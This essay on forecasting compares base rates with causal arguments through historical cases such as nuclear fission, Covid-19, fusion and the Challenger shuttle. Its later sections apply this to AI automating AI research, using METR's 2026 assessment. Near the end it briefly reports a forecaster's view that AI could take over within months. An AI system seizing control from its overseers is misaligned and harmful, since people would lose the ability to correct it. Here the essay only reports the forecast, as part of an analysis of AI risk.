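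The evidence is better for legislation in general. In *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model*, Nay (2017) trained statistical models on earlier Congresses and tested them on later ones, using nearly 70,000 bills introduced between 2001 and 2015. Of those bills, 2,513 became law, or about 3.6%. The models used each bill's wording and facts such as its sponsor and committee, and their predictions were better than giving every bill the average rate.

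A similar test on all AI bills would distinguish poorly between forecasters, because Brier scores differ little when events are rare. If 1.4% of bills become law, a forecaster who gives every bill a 1.4% chance scores 0.0138, and one who gives every bill no chance scores 0.0140. A test limited to bills that have left committee, which have closer to even odds of becoming law, would be much better at identifying who can forecast AI policy.

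## When a causal argument should override the historical record

Next year's bills will go through much the same committees and votes as this year's, so a forecaster needs a good reason to set aside the record of past bills. Judging how far to rely on a record is harder when the process that produced it may have changed.

*“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) begins with a case where forecasters should clearly trust the record. Students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished earlier essays, they also said one day before. Anyone can use that answer to predict when the next essay will be finished and ignore the student's reasons for expecting this time to be different. Yudkowsky compares the next essay to another ball drawn from the same barrel. Earlier draws have shown what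 the barrel contains, and the new essay differs from the earlier ones no more than they differ from one another.

Yudkowsky argued that self-improving AI does not belong with the past cases used to predict it. One LessWrong writer had dismissed it as another belief in the coming of a new world, a class with an alleged success rate of zero. Hanson classed it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky could have classed it with the origin of life, where anybody who expected things to carry on as before would have been badly wrong. He preferred to reason about causes, and accepted that this would give only weak and vague predictions. He objected most to the advice to stop listening to causal arguments because the outside view did better in experiments on when people finish essays and Christmas shopping.

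Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. He thought the inside and outside views lay on a continuum, and that the real issue was how well grounded a forecaster's concepts were. Anyone who forecasts with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" should say which details they leave out, and check how well other people have forecast with the same concepts.

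Hanson had made the same demand in 2008, in a long debate with Yudkowsky on his blog that the two later published as a book. MinibearRex (2012) summarises *Test Near, Apply Far*, one of Hanson's posts from the debate, as advice not to invent concepts that apply only to distant things, and to check first that any concept is useful on familiar cases. Another of his posts, *Vet Abstractions*, gives the example of new graduates, who overestimate how productive the abstractions they learned at college will make them. A few years later they are far more productive with the same abstractions, because they have learned the details.

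Yudkowsky also asked Hanson whether computer chips would have improved faster if the computers of 1970 had been able to run human-level researchers. Hanson pointed to a growth model he had built from standard economic parts. The model treats labour as a single quantity, and Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many researchers are not equivalent to the same researchers with a hundred times as long to think. More generally, several theories can fit the same historical record, so a good fit doesn't show which of them will hold outside that record.

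Without Hanson's test, any clever story could override any record. But the test favours concepts that worked before the change, which is a weakness if the change is real. Hanson used well-vetted concepts and still made a forecast that now looks poor. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put AI at least a century away, and perhaps several.

### Starting from the record and moving

Most working forecasters take a middle course. In *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, Beck advises starting from the base rate and departing from it only if the underlying conditions have changed dramatically. If in doubt, he would keep the base rate, because it reflects causes that nobody thought to list.

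Beck's example is American inflation after Covid-19. Inflation had passed 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years but in none of the last 30, so the base rate was somewhere between 0% and 20%. Hardly any of those years had included a pandemic, and in 2022 prices rose by 8%. Beck admits that he stayed too close to the base rate. But the call was harder than it looks, because anyone who remembered an earlier warning about inflation had a reason to distrust a new one. In 2010 a group of economists and investors had warned in an open letter that the US central bank's bond purchases risked inflation, and inflation then stayed low for a decade.

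A forecaster can quantify the middle course by averaging the two probabilities, weighting the causal model's by the chance that the model applies. If an event's probability is 2% based on the record and 90% based on the model, and the model has a 30% chance of applying, the weighted average is about 28%. Nearly all of that comes from the model, so the model's weight matters much more than whether the record's figure is 2% or 1%. The forecaster can estimate the weight partly from how often similar models have been right, which is itself a base rate. One reader of Yudkowsky's post cited such a track record, saying that smart people's predictions of the future have done very badly even though they all had good inside-view reasons.

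### Three causal forecasts that won

The table compares six well-known forecasts.

| Forecast | What the record suggested | What the causal argument predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction (1933) | No known nuclear reaction was a practical source of power | The right element would sustain a chain reaction | The first reactor ran in 1942 |
| Covid-19 (January 2020) | SARS and MERS had each killed fewer than 1,000 people | Cases were doubling every 6.4 days and would spread worldwide | At least 7 million deaths |
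| Global warming (early 1970s) | Temperatures had drifted slightly down for 30 years | Carbon dioxide would warm the planet | About 1°C of warming |
| Metal prices (1980) | Metals had become cheaper over the long run, by Simon's reckoning | Population growth would make them scarce and expensive | All five metals in the bet became cheaper |
| Fusion power (1955) | No controlled fusion, and later a run of missed dates | Controlled fusion within 20 years | No plant sells electricity |
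| Space shuttle (before 1986) | About 1 rocket in 25 failed, or 1 in 50 for mature designs | 1 loss in 100,000 flights | 2 losses in 135 flights |

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". He was right about every reaction then known. Leo Szilard read about the speech and realised that an element which released two neutrons for each one it absorbed would set off a chain reaction. He did not know of such an element and spent years testing the wrong ones. By December 1938 he was ready to give up his patent on the idea. That month, chemists in Berlin split uranium. Early in 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. In March Szilard and a colleague detected the extra neutrons. Szilard was right from the start, but it was reasonable to give his argument little weight before 1939 because nobody had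 shown that the element existed.

The Covid-19 forecast became convincing within weeks. By 17 January 2020, China had confirmed 41 cases in Wuhan, but researchers at Imperial College London estimated that there were about 1,700, based on three cases that travellers had carried abroad. Wuhan's airport served 19 million people, and about 3,300 passengers a day flew abroad from it, so an infected person had roughly a 1 in 580 chance of flying out during the ten days before doctors would detect the infection. Two weeks later, a team in Hong Kong estimated that cases were doubling every 6.4 days, which would multiply them more than 600-fold in two months if nothing slowed the spread. Governments had contained SARS largely because people were most infectious after they fell ill. The new virus also spread before symptoms appeared, so the SARS record was a poor guide.

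Climate scientists could rely on physics much older than their forecasts, because laboratory measurements had shown since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, scored 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the later temperatures, and the number rose to 14 after the researchers corrected for differences between the levels of greenhouse gases and other influences that modellers had assumed and the actual levels. A temperature forecast needs both the physics and a guess about emissions, and the physics was the more reliable of the two.

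### Three records that won

In 1980 Ehrlich, whose warnings of famine had already failed, bet the economist Julian Simon that $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten would become more expensive over ten years. All five metals fell in price after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Ehrlich's model had left out the ways people respond to high prices, such as opening mines and using substitutes. Simon may have had the better theory, but the bet is weaker evidence for it than its fame suggests, because he was also lucky in the decade it covered. Economists later checked the same bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 60% of them.

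Fusion is a more serious warning because the mechanism was real. It powers the Sun, and engineers had already used it in a bomb by 1955, when Homi Bhabha, the president of a United Nations conference, predicted that people would control it within two decades. A 1976 American plan projected a working demonstration reactor by about 1990 if the government spent as much as researchers could use. Progress was also fast by the standard measure of fusion performance, which doubled roughly every two years from about 1970 to the late 1990s. In 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put in, but the lasers had drawn about 100 times that output from the grid. Supporters say that governments never paid for the 1976 plan. That is true, but forecasting a date that depends on funding also requires forecasting the funding.

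The shuttle is the clearest of the three. In an appendix to the official report on the *Challenger* disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle on any one flight at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights. Feynman thought great care might bring the rate down to 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39% at the engineers' rate. The managers had also ignored evidence against their model. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals between rocket segments on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any erosion.

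### What a fair sample would need

These six cases can't show whether causal arguments usually predict better than the historical record, because people remember the cases for how they turned out. Suppose 100 people predict a break with the past and ten are right. If historians remember half of the successes and one in 20 of the failures, they will remember about five of each, and such predictions will seem to come true about half the time. Few people now recall that in July 2009 British officials planned for up to 65,000 deaths from swine flu, which killed fewer than 500 people in Britain. That figure was a worst case rather than a prediction, but it came from the same sort of model that did well in 2020.

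A fair test of causal arguments against base rates would use questions picked by a rule before anyone knew the answers. For each question, one person would write down a base rate from a class fixed in advance, another would write down a probability from a causal model, and both forecasts would get a Brier score. The sample would have to include the many questions on which nothing changed. If the better method scored better on 60% of questions, it would take about 200 independent questions to show this reliably.

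The closest thing to such a test is Green and Armstrong's experiment on conflicts, in which experts who overrode their own analogies were right less often than if they had followed them. The experiment included few overrides, and none concerned AI, so it is only a mild reason to distrust overriding.

### When a causal model has earned more weight

The six cases suggest four things to look for, though rules drawn from so few cases, with outcomes already known, can easily fit by accident.

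A causal model deserves more weight if people have tested its mechanism on other cases, as they had with the physics of carbon dioxide. But a tested mechanism shows only that something can happen. When it happens also depends on engineering and money, so understanding the physics of fusion is not enough to forecast the date of fusion power.

Intermediate predictions help more, but only if they test the doubtful step, as Szilard's neutron measurement did. Fusion performance improved rapidly, but that was weak evidence on the doubtful step, which was whether anyone could build an affordable power station. When an intermediate prediction fails, as with the shuttle's seals, forecasters should give the model less weight without waiting for the final outcome.

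A causal argument is also stronger when someone can identify what has changed in the process that produced the historical record. Examples include a virus that spreads before symptoms appear and a steady rise in carbon dioxide. NASA's managers identified no comparable change and argued only that a crewed vehicle must be very reliable, which is a standard it ought to meet.

Finally, similar models should not have a history of failing. This condition is the easiest of the four to misuse, because deciding which models are similar means choosing a reference class, and a critic can always find one made up of discredited models. The condition works best when the earlier models shared the same doubtful step, as successive fusion timetables did.

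### AI that speeds up AI research

The claim that AI will soon automate AI research is a good test of these conditions, because much of the disagreement about dates depends on it. According to the argument in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, AI agents may match human researchers at months-long projects in under a decade if trends hold. Some economic models predict that years of progress would then take months. The historical record offers little support for this, since engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without causing such an acceleration.

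The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it.

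| How METR measured the acceleration | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

If AI caused 80% of the increase, it raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate on the first measure, but only 1.3 times on the last. Outsiders can't easily choose between these figures, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

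**The mechanism.** Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to how much AI must be helping researchers. The capability of a model depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If computation keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress, and Cotra allows for two to three times. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

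rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computation),

so with the same computation, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times, since the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. She describes the result as researchers living ten days for each day outside, and doubts that any number of new employees could have the same effect. This is close to Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 argument about speed and numbers.

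Under the square-root assumption, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes 6.3 times the labour. If labour had 70% of the importance instead of half, it would take 3.7 times the labour, and at 30% it would take 21 times. Anthropic's staff report a gain of about 12 times, but people judge such gains badly. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since. METR had trouble repeating the trial, partly because programmers did not want to give up AI on the tasks where they expected it to help most.

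Kwa, who works at METR, gives a reason to expect a smaller effect. If coding speeds up but the rest of research is a strict bottleneck, the extra code soon stops helping. A task that was half coding can go at most twice as fast, even if coding takes no time. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Nobody has tested either model on past cases in the way Hanson wanted, so the mechanism is plausible, but estimates of its strength rest largely on assumptions.

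In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compare METR's figures with *AI 2027*, a scenario some of them published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. They find that the AI-driven speed-up of this research is five months ahead of the scenario, which they call very unexpected. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had recently given only a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would arrive before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. When a result favours a theory more strongly than its supporters expected, it is evidence for the theory,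 but weaker evidence than a success they had confidently predicted.

Other measures are changing quickly too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of these tasks involve software and have checkable answers.

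Sceptics reply that such tasks are the wrong test, much as fusion performance was. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. This is a serious objection to treating benchmark results as a measure of ordinary research, but it affects forecast dates less than it seems to. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, gaps of this size amount to a delay of about a year and a half. Naam's more damaging finding is that task lengths in OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

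The best reason to give the historical record less weight is that the process behind it may have changed. For most of the history of AI, companies got more research labour by hiring people. If better models now supply much of that labour, each improvement in the models helps produce the next, and the old rate of improvement was measured before that loop existed. The main evidence for this change is METR's judgement that AI causes most of the acceleration, which is also the part of the case that outsiders can least check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. But Bot Mutiny reports that, according to METR, AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, despite "signs of life".

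Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this evidence is a strong reason to expect the automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an *intelligence explosion*, in which progress keeps accelerating afterwards until AI is far beyond human ability. A doubling without more computation rules out the strongest claims that experiments are the bottleneck, but computation could still become one later. Some algorithms may also work only in larger models, and clever labour can't substitute for model size. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, though Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

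In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century, and that it would design still better machines. The same year, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, expected machines to do any work a person could within 20 years. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko revised its own rules and won a war-game tournament, then ran out of useful revisions. These failures are a fair reason for caution, but they are less damaging than fusion's, because most of them came from being unable to build a machine that could do useful research at all, and recent systems can. It remains doubtful whether AI that improves AI would make larger gains with each round, but this has hardly been tested.

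Several well-known forecasters have moved their dates since the report appeared. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists some of them, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Most were responding to the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The causal argument has done well enough to outweigh the historical record on whether AI is speeding up AI research, because the record now includes that speed-up. How much weight to give the causal argument for an intelligence explosion is still a matter of judgement. Suppose the record implies a 3% chance of an explosion within two years and the causal model implies 70%. A forecaster who thinks the model has a 25% chance of applying ends up at about 20%, and one who thinks it has a 60% chance ends up at about 43%. Lowering the 3% to zero would reduce these forecasts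 by only one or two percentage points. The forecasters would learn far more from finding out whether the speed-up keeps growing when computation does not than from refining the 3%.
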